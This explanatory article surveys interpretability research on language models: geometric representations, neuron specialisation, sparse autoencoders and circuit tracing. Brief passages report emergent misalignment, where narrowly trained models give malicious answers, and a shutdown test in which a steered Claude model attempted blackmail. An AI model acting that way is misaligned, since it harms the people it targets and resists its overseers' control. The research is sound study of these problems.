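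The evidence that Claude uses this curve is strong. In one example, the current line had 42 characters and the next word was "aluminum". Gurnee and colleagues changed only the activity within the six dimensions, replacing the average for 42 with the average for other counts, and this changed whether the model broke the line. Removing the count's dimensions had a large effect only where the next token was a line break.

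The explanation also predicted a new error. Some of the counting heads respond to "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum text, these heads attended partly to it, and the model no longer predicted the line break properly. Of 180 two-character sequences, most had a moderate effect, but a few, mainly from code, were as disruptive as "@@".

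Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and patching, but made little progress because they did not know which quantities to look for. They found the curve after separating the model's activity into features with a relative of the sparse autoencoder. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* describes a similar search in open models that recovered features for position in the line, though the automatic labels for those features often missed their role in counting.

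### A map of the night sky

Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, reported a curved surface in larger models. They tested seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters, giving each one phrases such as "on star charts X sits beside", where X was one of 188 stars, constellations and other objects. They reduced each model's internal activity to its eight main directions of variation and fitted a linear probe to positions on a sphere, leaving out one object at a time.

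In six of the models, the best R² was between 0.65 and 0.85, with a median error of 12 to 21 degrees. A typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees, so the map usually puts an object in roughly the right part of the sky. Berdnikov and Liokumovich also checked whether the map was flat. A flat chart has to cut the sky somewhere, which puts neighbouring stars on either side of the cut far apart. They found no such cut in the distances in the models' activity.

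The study did not edit the sphere, so whether the models use it is unknown, but there are reasons to doubt that they do. When models that reason before answering were asked directly for coordinates, they placed most of the stars and other non-constellation objects within one degree, far more precisely than the sphere would allow. The seventh model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, did about as well as the others although its sphere was much weaker. The sphere also nearly disappeared from the eight main directions when the phrase was about something else, such as an object's age. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) traces the sphere to the statistics of words in guides for stargazers. Like the statistics of months, these could produce the shape whether or not a model uses it.

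### Different neurons for different kinds of task

Probes test for one kind of information at a time, but other researchers have asked how a model divides its work between components. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 tasks in four areas: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. The study tested six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

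For each task, Han and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They scored every feed-forward neuron by multiplying the change in its activity between the two prompts by the sensitivity of the answer to that neuron. A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the difference and affects the output. They kept the top 0.1% for each task, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

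They measured overlap as the number of neurons two tasks share, divided by the number that appear in either set. Tasks in the same area overlapped by 12.9% on average, and tasks in different areas by 3.0%. For two sets of 2,000 neurons, those percentages correspond to about 457 and 117 shared neurons. Two random sets of that size would share only about two, so the areas are distinct but still share far more neurons than chance would produce. Neurons for all four areas are found together in the middle and later layers, so the areas are not regions in the ordinary sense.

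Han and colleagues then tested whether the neurons matter. While the model did one task, they gave the top neurons for another task the activity those neurons would have had on the alternative prompt.

| Source of the neurons | Loss of accuracy on other tasks in the same area | Loss of accuracy in other areas |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
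| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This is direct evidence that the models use these groups of neurons, and the pattern held in all six. It is less certain what the groups have in common. Nine of the 20 formal tasks are variants of arithmetic, and seven of the nine physical tasks share a template, so some of the overlap could come from similar prompts. Han and colleagues offer two checks. GPT-2, an older model that could not do the reasoning tasks, separated language from the rest but not the three kinds of reasoning from each other. Overlap between neurons also still carried information about the areas after the researchers controlled for how similar the prompts were in meaning.

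### The synergistic core

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, ignored what components represent and measured how they share information. Their method divides the information that two sources, X₁ and X₂, give about a target Y into four parts:

I(Y; X₁, X₂) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

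Redundant information is available from either source alone, while synergistic information is available only from both together. For example, if Y is whether two fair coin flips match, seeing one coin doesn't help predict Y, but seeing both determines it, so all the information about Y is synergistic.

The researchers recorded the length of each attention head's output vector at every token of a 100-token answer. For each pair of heads, they calculated how much synergistic and redundant information persisted from one token to the next, and ranked the heads. In models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, heads in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, while those in the early and late layers were mostly redundant. The same pattern appeared among the "experts" in DeepSeek V2 Lite, a model that uses only some of these blocks for each token. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters,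 the pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually.

Switching off the most synergistic heads first changed the models' output more than switching off heads in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads also reduced accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding noise to random or redundant heads. So these heads matter, and *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) calls the core "causally necessary". But it is less clear that they matter because they are synergistic. They are concentrated in the middle layers, while the random heads came from the whole model, so the difference could partly reflect depth. Comparing them with less synergistic heads from the same layers would help separate the effects of synergy and depth.

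A training experiment adds some support. The researchers updated only half of the heads in a small mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. With reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, updating the synergistic half gave better results than updating a random or redundant half. With supervised training on worked solutions, the choice made no significant difference. The experiment used only this one model, trained five times under each condition. The method also leaves out the feed-forward layers, where Han and colleagues found their specialised neurons, and it measures the length of a head's output but not its content.

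### Likeness to the brain

Researchers have compared all three kinds of structure to the brain. Gurnee and colleagues compare their counting features, each active over a range of line positions, to place cells, which fire when a mouse is in a particular location, though they note that the analogy is imperfect. Han and colleagues chose their four areas to match four networks in the human brain. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues compare the middle layers to brain regions that some neuroscientists associate with a "global workspace", where different streams of information meet.

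*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023), which shares an author with the study by Han and colleagues, had already predicted that capable models would need separate components for language and for other kinds of thought. It also accepted that a system without this division could in theory behave the same way. The new results fit the prediction, but Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of their tasks have never been tested on people in a brain scanner. They assigned each of these tasks to a brain network based on general knowledge of that network.

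The explanation for the similarity is also a hypothesis. One theory holds that brains specialise to save energy. A language model has no similar need to limit how many neurons are active, so Han and colleagues suggest another cause: using separate neurons for different computations keeps them from interfering with each other, both while the model is learning them and when it performs them. They did not test this by training models with more or less interference.

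The comparison of synergy depends on how the researchers defined a moment in time for a transformer. Brain activity unfolds continuously, but for the transformer they treated each generated token as one moment. Their hypothesis makes the falsifiable prediction that stimulating the synergistic regions of a person's brain should make it harder to apply a learned rule in a new setting, without affecting performance on the task where the person learned it.

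## Separating a model's activity into concepts

Han and colleagues sorted neurons by task without asking what any single neuron stands for. One way to find out what a neuron stands for is to collect the inputs that activate it, but these inputs often seem unrelated. The best-known case is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, which responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons "polysemantic". If most neurons in a lender's language model were polysemantic, a list of those active when it refused an application would explain very little.

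Since 2022, the leading explanation for why neurons are hard to understand has been that networks store concepts in overlapping form. The usual remedy is to train a second network to separate them. In late 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and in Anthropic's fellowship programme challenged this view, arguing that neurons are much easier to understand than the field had assumed.

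### Superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to store more features, each standing for one concept, than they had dimensions. The network receives a list x of feature strengths, compresses it into a shorter vector h, and tries to recover the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, b is a list of adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

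Suppose there are three features but only two dimensions. The network can point the features 120° apart, along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866). When only the first feature is active, h is (1, 0). To read each feature, the network multiplies h by that feature's direction, entry by entry, and adds up the results, which gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative readings are interference from the first feature. ReLU sets them to zero, so with b at zero the network recovers the list exactly.

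The readings become inaccurate when features are active together. If the first two are both active at strength 1, h is (0.5, 0.866) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the network recovers both features at half strength. If all three are active at strength 1, their directions cancel out and h is zero.

The value of overlap therefore depends on how often features coincide. If each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, overlap produces an average squared error of about 0.00015. A network that gives two features a dimension each and omits the third has an error of 0.01, because it misses the third feature whenever that feature is active. But if each feature is active half the time, overlap produces an error of 0.56, compared with 0.5 for omitting one feature. Most concepts are rare in ordinary text, so superposition seemed a plausible strategy for language models.

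Superposition would also explain polysemantic neurons. If the two dimensions in the example are two neurons, the first responds to all three features and the second to two of them. However, finding a polysemantic neuron is not enough to establish superposition, because a neuron can respond to unrelated things for other reasons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three, one of which is that features may be at right angles to each other but not line up with the neurons. Two features could then fit into two neurons without interference, yet each neuron would respond to both.

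### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts correspond to directions that don't line up with neurons, researchers have to find the directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a list f of feature strengths, and a decoder, which turns the list back into an approximation of x:

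f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

Here E and D are matrices, and b and c are offsets, all learned during training. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. The list f is usually much longer than x, but most of its entries should be zero for any one token. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on the total strength of the features, weighted by λ. Researchers limit the length of D's columns, which are the feature directions, because otherwise training could make the penalty negligible by making every strength tiny and every direction very long.

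The earlier example shows why the penalty is necessary. Suppose the dictionary contains the three directions at 120° and the activation is (0.5, 0.866). Strengths of 1, 1 and 0 reproduce it exactly, but so do 2, 2 and 1, or 3, 3 and 2, because equal amounts of all three directions cancel out. Only their penalties differ, at 2λ, 5λ and 8λ, so the loss is lowest for the first set, which uses only two features. Some newer versions replace the penalty with a fixed limit on how many features can be active at once.

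A probe requires researchers to decide in advance what to look for, while a sparse autoencoder produces its dictionary from unlabelled activations. The dictionary still depends on researchers' choices, including its size, and a larger dictionary may split a single concept into several narrower features. A general feature may also stay inactive when a more specific one covers the same case. For example, a feature for American cities might not activate on "Boston" because Boston has its own feature.

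Another choice is to give each feature in the dictionary a single direction. Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the character count along a curve, so such a dictionary needs a series of features to cover neighbouring ranges of the count. Goodfire's "block-sparse featurizers", described in TechTalks' *Why Goodfire’s block-sparse featurizers are a breakthrough in AI interpretability* (2026), use subspaces with several dimensions instead, so one unit could in principle represent a whole curve.

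### Naming features and changing them

Training produces features that are numbered but not named. To label a feature, researchers collect the passages in which it is most active and look for what those passages have in common. They also check which output tokens the feature's direction makes more likely. Researchers often use a language model to do this, since a dictionary can contain millions of features.

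To test a label, researchers can steer with the feature by setting its strength to a value s of their choice:

x′ = x + (s − fᵢ)dᵢ

Here fᵢ is the feature's current strength and dᵢ is its direction. The formula does not change the rest of the activation, including whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), which made the method famous, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. The researchers trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream in the middle of the model. One feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text. When they fixed the feature at ten times its highest observed strength, Claude claimed to be the bridge. The dictionaries were far from complete.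 Claude could name every borough of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. About 65% of that dictionary's features never became active on a large sample of text.

A year later, OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used the method to investigate a safety problem. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which is known as emergent misalignment. The researchers compared features in GPT-4o before and after such training, and a "toxic persona" feature was among those that became more active. In ordinary text, this feature responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the retrained models made such answers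 less common. The feature was useful because it connected the narrow training to the model's answers to unrelated questions.

Labels are a less reliable guide to what a feature does in a particular answer. Goel, Kauvar and Turner described a simple example of this failure in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026). They asked a model for the color of grass and found two active features that both seemed to mean "green". The passages that activated them most strongly were similar, and both features made green-related words more likely. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature fed into later features for numerical color codes. When they asked for the code for green instead, suppressing this feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

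They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar features. Only one feature in each group affected the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group, with 0 as a perfect score and 0.5 as the average for guessing. It scored 0.457 from the activating passages alone and 0.446 when it also saw the favoured output words. When it was also shown the later features that each one connects to, its score improved to 0.355. Ten groups are a small sample, but Claude did little better than chance with the standard evidence for a label. A feature labelled "low income" could be active while a model assesses a loan application and still have no effect on the refusal.

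The same problem arises in safety testing. One scenario includes information that Claude Haiku 4.5 will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. The model normally identifies the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Goel, Kauvar and Turner found several features related to desperation, and strengthening one of them led the model to attempt blackmail. Strengthening the others did not, and their connections suggested that they represented talk about desperation instead.

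Reading features also takes a lot of work. A second issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) reported that even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which concern grammar or word choice. Researchers in the company's fellowship programme tried training the autoencoder on the residual stream averaged over a whole turn of the conversation. In one test, an assistant was asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it and answered 95. The most active features from an ordinary autoencoder concerned numbers and arithmetic, while the most active feature from the one trained on averages concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

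However, averaging lost some detail. A model judge picked the right turn out of ten 95% of the time when given ordinary features and 74% of the time when given averaged ones. Yet it chose the averaged features as the better description of the turn in 77% of comparisons.

### The case for neurons

All of this assumes that researchers need a new dictionary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), at the research organisation Transluce and at Stanford University, questioned that assumption in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. Earlier studies had compared sparse autoencoders with the combined output of a feed-forward layer, in which the separate neurons are no longer visible. Arora and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders with the activity of the individual neurons, before the layer adds up their output vectors.

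One study examined how Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, chooses between verbs such as "is" and "are". The researchers kept a small set of neurons, set all the others to their average activity, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb survived. Circuits built from neuron activity were about 100 times smaller than those built from the layers' combined output. With a better method of choosing neurons, about 200 preserved nearly all of the preference, so neurons did about as well as the autoencoder features. The test covers only one grammatical rule in template sentences, but it contradicts a common argument for using features instead of neurons, that any behaviour would involve too many neurons.

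In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued more broadly, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition, some of which he had helped produce. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, as though the network were storing the car there for later use. Cammarata now points out that no later neuron uses that combination, so it stores nothing. He also thinks the neuron that responded to cats and cars detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) account of an article in MIT Technology Review.

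Under superposition, a network that runs short of neurons should begin to combine unrelated concepts. In his most direct test of this, Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 that differed in size by a factor of 300. He found that neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than several unrelated ones. He had once found almost no interpretable neurons in the original network's last layer. After changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data, he judged 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. This is good evidence that the original network was a misleading example, but weaker evidence about language models.

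For those, Cammarata relies on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A neuron's activity in such a model can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign, or "pole", separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Studies in 2023 had found neurons much less interpretable. In one, the median neuron of a one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In another, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable even by the loosest measure.

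Part of the difference comes from what Cammarata counts as a single job. He argues that a neuron often begins by detecting one pattern and comes to detect neighbouring ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call its inputs unrelated. He acknowledges that the percentages depend on what one counts as a single job and how much weak activity one includes, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis.

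Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, published Goodfire's technical results in November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture-of-experts" model, which sends each token to only a few of its many blocks of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the selected blocks raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They concluded that strong activations account for most of the model's performance, so they concentrated on describing those.

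Tigges and colleagues judged whether a neuron has one function or several by tracing which earlier components drove it and which later ones used its output, rather than by whether its inputs looked alike. They then grouped similar cases together. Most neurons had either a single group or one that mattered far more than the rest, but they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested whether it predicted the neuron's behaviour:

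| Test of the description | Result |
|---|---|
| Can a judge model tell whether the neuron will fire in a passage, compared with random text? | 95% accuracy |
| Can activity simulated from the description repair the damage from removing the neuron? | 73% of the damage that could be repaired |
| Can a writer use the description to produce text that activates the neuron? | Stronger activity than anywhere in 10 billion tokens of text |

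The first test is fairly easy to pass, because random text rarely resembles the passages that activate a given neuron. A description as vague as "ships" could pass even if the neuron responded only to the Titanic. The second test is harder, because the description must capture enough of the neuron's activity for the model to work properly, but this test covers only strong activations.

### What a neuron adds

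The older studies examined what makes a neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, instead examined what a neuron contributes when it fires. They translated each neuron's output vector into words with the Jacobian lens, a method that lists the words an internal activation makes the model more likely to say.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. On the older test the neuron looks polysemantic, because these inputs have nothing else obvious in common. An automated description of the neuron, made with a method that Transluce researchers published in 2024, covers only when it activates and does not mention the name. A description can therefore be accurate about a neuron's inputs but leave out what the neuron does.

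Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a share of cases, not neurons, so it can't be compared directly with Cammarata's 90%. The result is also compatible with the older finding that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, because the John neuron contributes unrelated concepts only at different times and so would not count towards the 1%.

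They also addressed two other objections to studying neurons. The first was that each layer might represent the same concept differently. But when they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. The second was that models spread facts over many neurons. They found that this was true, since they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still follow how the model recalled it.

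Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a second study, tested whether neurons are useful in practice. It chose neurons by what activates them and what they add, without further training. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in retrained models, including models with emergent misalignment, which OpenAI had studied with a sparse autoencoder.

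### Replies and open questions

Several researchers think Cammarata's essay promised too much. In the replies that *Media Monitor* reports, Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall understanding of models. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internal workings. The November studies came after these replies and address part of Potts's complaint by supplying measurements. Hilton's objection is harder to answer, because a researcher may know what most neurons do individually without knowing how they work together. Cammarata himself says it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

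*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that, in the image model AlexNet, the main directions of variation in the activity gave more complete and more understandable explanations than single neurons did. Cammarata blames the architecture for the confusing neurons in InceptionV1, and the same might be true of AlexNet, which is even older. If so, how readable neurons are depends on the network's design, and researchers would have to check each new one. testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that outsiders can't tell whether interpretability results apply to architectures that companies keep private, although some of them probably do.

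The most detailed reply to Goodfire's figure of 92.2% is *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026). It measured how many neurons a model must keep for each token if its loss may rise by no more than 2.9%, using 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In the Gemma 3 family, the required share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number required rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of models without mixture-of-experts layers, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1.

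The model that Goodfire tested also looked less sparse under a broader count. Tigges and colleagues had left untouched one block of neurons that processes every token. With that block included, their method kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together was more efficient and needed 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the way the models sort tokens between blocks. inneratom-ai has not yet checked whether this applies to the model Goodfire tested.

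These counts are consistent with the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found, because preserving a preference for "are" over "is" takes far fewer neurons than preserving the model's predictions for every possible next token. Even if all 286,000 neurons had accurate descriptions, nobody could read them as an explanation of one word. Explaining an answer requires asking a narrower question, such as why the model chose "refuse" over "approve", and then finding the components that made the difference.

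## Tracing the steps behind a single answer

Circuit tracing finds the internal steps that led a model to produce one token. Anthropic published the method in March 2025 in two papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains it, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. For each prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others and by how much.

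### From a prompt to a graph

The researchers first train a replacement for the model's feed-forward layers. A transcoder takes the input of a feed-forward layer and predicts its output, using a few active features from a large dictionary. It can therefore stand in for the layer's computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder only reconstructs activity that the model has already computed. Ameisen and colleagues used a "cross-layer" transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the feed-forward output at that layer and all later layers. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

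Letting a feature write to several layers makes the graphs shorter, because models often repeat the same information from layer to layer. For an analogy whose answer was Copenhagen's country, a transcoder with separate features for each layer produced a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced this path to features in the first layer. But it also hid a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened each other, and the original model may work that way.

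The replacement is only a rough copy of the model. In an 18-layer research model, it predicted the same most likely next token as the original for about half of the test prompts. To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore adjust the replacement for that prompt. They fix each head's attention weights and the factors that rescale the residual stream at their values in the original model. They also measure the transcoder's error at each layer and position and add it back as a constant called an "error node". With these changes, the output matches the original model's exactly. An error node can influence features and the output, but it has no inputs and no label, so the graph leaves that part of the computation unexplained.

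With attention and rescaling fixed, the contribution of one feature to another is a simple product:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the activation of the source feature s on this prompt, and w(s→t) is its effective connection weight to the target feature t. That weight is the sum over every route from s to t through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads, excluding routes that pass through other features. The contributions, or edges, leading into a feature add up to its total input. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes "Austin", so its edge is 4 × 0.5 = 2. If a "capital" feature contributes 1.2 and an error node contributes −0.2, the Austin feature receives 3 in total, two-thirds of it from "Texas". The Austin feature becomes active if this total exceeds its threshold.

 

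Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They make all the edges positive and scale them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. If N is the resulting table of edges, the influence of every node on every other, by paths of any length, is

N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

For example, "Texas" might directly supply 20% of the input to the output "Austin". It might also supply 60% of the input to an intermediate feature, which in turn supplies 50% of the input to "Austin". The total influence of "Texas" on "Austin" would then be 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.5. By default, the researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves one node in ten and about one edge in 500.

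A person then labels the remaining features and groups those that play a similar role. In a prompt about an invented National Digital Analytics Group, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. The model needed only the word's first letter to complete the acronym, so the researchers treated the three features as one. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed.

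The graph is a hypothesis, because the replacement model could reach the right output by a different route from the original model. The researchers therefore test it by changing features in the original model. They usually set a group of features to the negative of its normal activity and compare the effects with those predicted from the graph. With attention fixed, a feature's direct effect on the next one is almost certain to match the prediction, so effects further along and changes in the answer are better evidence. They often had to push features well below zero to change an answer, they suspect because their features capture only part of each mechanism.

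### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The clearest results come from the prompt "calc: 36+59=". There are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99, so the researchers could record each feature's activity on all of them.

One path through the graph estimates the size of the sum. Features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. Another path computes the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates features for sums ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so the two paths together give the answer. The graph also contains a path of intermediate precision, which this simplified account leaves out.

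The features for combinations act like entries in a memorised addition table. The model needs them because no single feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. A feature's input adds one contribution from each number, and the feature is active when that input exceeds a threshold. Suppose a feature that reads the numbers directly is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The same four contributions make up the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the total input is the same for both pairs of sums. At least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must therefore also activate the feature, although neither equals 5. A later feature can detect the sum by combining several table entries.

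Interventions largely confirmed the two paths. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, activity fell along the whole last-digit path but mostly persisted on the path for size. Claude answered 98, which has the right tens digit and ends in 8, as if the last-digit path had added 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, when the same pattern would predict 92. The experiment is good evidence that the paths are separate, but weaker evidence about exactly how they combine.

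The model also uses the table entry for 6 and 9 outside arithmetic prompts. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the next token was the year, 1995. Adding the volume number to 1959 gives that year. When they replaced the entry with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A researcher who studied only sums would have described the entry too narrowly.

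When asked how it got 95, Claude described carrying the one, the schoolbook method mentioned in the introduction. The researchers also traced the answer in that conversation and found the same features as before. A reader would have no reason to doubt Claude's description, because the schoolbook method is valid and gives the right result. But the description leaves out the estimate of size, which the interventions had shown to affect the answer.

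Arithmetic also gave the researchers an unusual chance to check their labels, because they could list the possible sums. When they labelled features from examples of text alone, they made many mistakes, such as taking the entry for 6 and 9 to be a feature for sums ending in 5. Nobody can list every possible loan application, so similar mistakes in a lender's graph would be much harder to discover.

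### A capital and a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contains one route that works out the state first and another that uses a memorised answer. In the first, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". In the second, "Dallas" features promote "Austin" directly.

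The interventions support the two-step route. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left those for naming a capital largely unchanged, and Claude named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made Claude give answers that were not capitals. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar question about Oakland changed the answer to Sacramento, so the same intermediate step seems to work for different cities. Replacing Texas with places that are not US states sometimes required a stronger intervention.

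For the rhyme, Claude had to add a second line to "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote one ending in "rabbit". The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active on the line break, before the second line began. Anthropic reports that they had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead, and had expected it to write the line word by word and choose a rhyme only at the end.

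The introduction described how suppressing "rabbit" or adding "green" changed the last word of the line. Steering towards "green" worked only at the line break. The planned word also affected the words leading up to it, since the "rabbit" features promoted the comparison "like a". In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a planned word made Claude end the line with it in 70% of cases. This is strong evidence that Claude can choose a word in advance and write towards it. It is less clear how often it does so, because the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, the transcoder may have missed the features, or Claude may not have planned ahead.

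### Coverage and cost

The researchers selected these cases from their successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A lender relying on this method could not promise every applicant an explanation.

Tracing fails on some prompts because the transcoder doesn't capture enough of the model's activity. In one test, Claude refused a request for malicious software. The request had scrambled spelling and capitals, and almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, which represent activity the transcoder missed. The researchers therefore could not trace where the refusal came from.

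Other graphs miss the important step because the method takes the model's attention as given. When Claude chose option B in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph led back to the letter B in the list of options. It did not show why the model attended to that option, which is the step that would explain its answer. In another example, a text mentioned "Aunt Sally" and later repeated "Aunt". The graph traced the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but missed the matching process that researchers had already found in induction heads.

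A graph also includes only active features, although an answer can depend on a feature being inactive. Claude has features that lead it to decline a question, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. To explain why Claude answered, a researcher must know to look for these inactive features. Lindsey and colleagues found them by comparing questions about Michael Jordan with questions about an invented "Michael Batkin".

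Tracing an answer takes a lot of computing and human time. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip for a model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,844 hours, with a larger dictionary, for a model with 9 billion. Each model needs this training only once, but in 2025 researchers had to spend a few hours reading every graph, and many real documents are far longer than the prompts they studied.

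### What later work has changed

Outside researchers gained access to the method in May 2025. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for popular open models, with a viewer on the website Neuronpedia. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode Research then collaborated on replications and extensions, which Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe.

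Two months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed the gap in attention. A head's attention score depends on the product of a query and a key. If each position's activity is a sum of features, the score is therefore a sum over pairs of features, one from each position:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢ · Mvⱼ) + remaining terms

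Here aᵢ and uᵢ are the strength and direction of a feature at the current position, bⱼ and vⱼ are the strength and direction of a feature at the earlier position, and M combines the head's query and key weights. The remaining terms account for fixed offsets and for what the features do not reconstruct. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributed to each edge in the graph.

In the "Aunt Sally" text, the relevant heads attended both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the features for such names from the heads' keys, Claude stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to "correct answer" features on option B. The method recovered steps that were missing from the March graphs.

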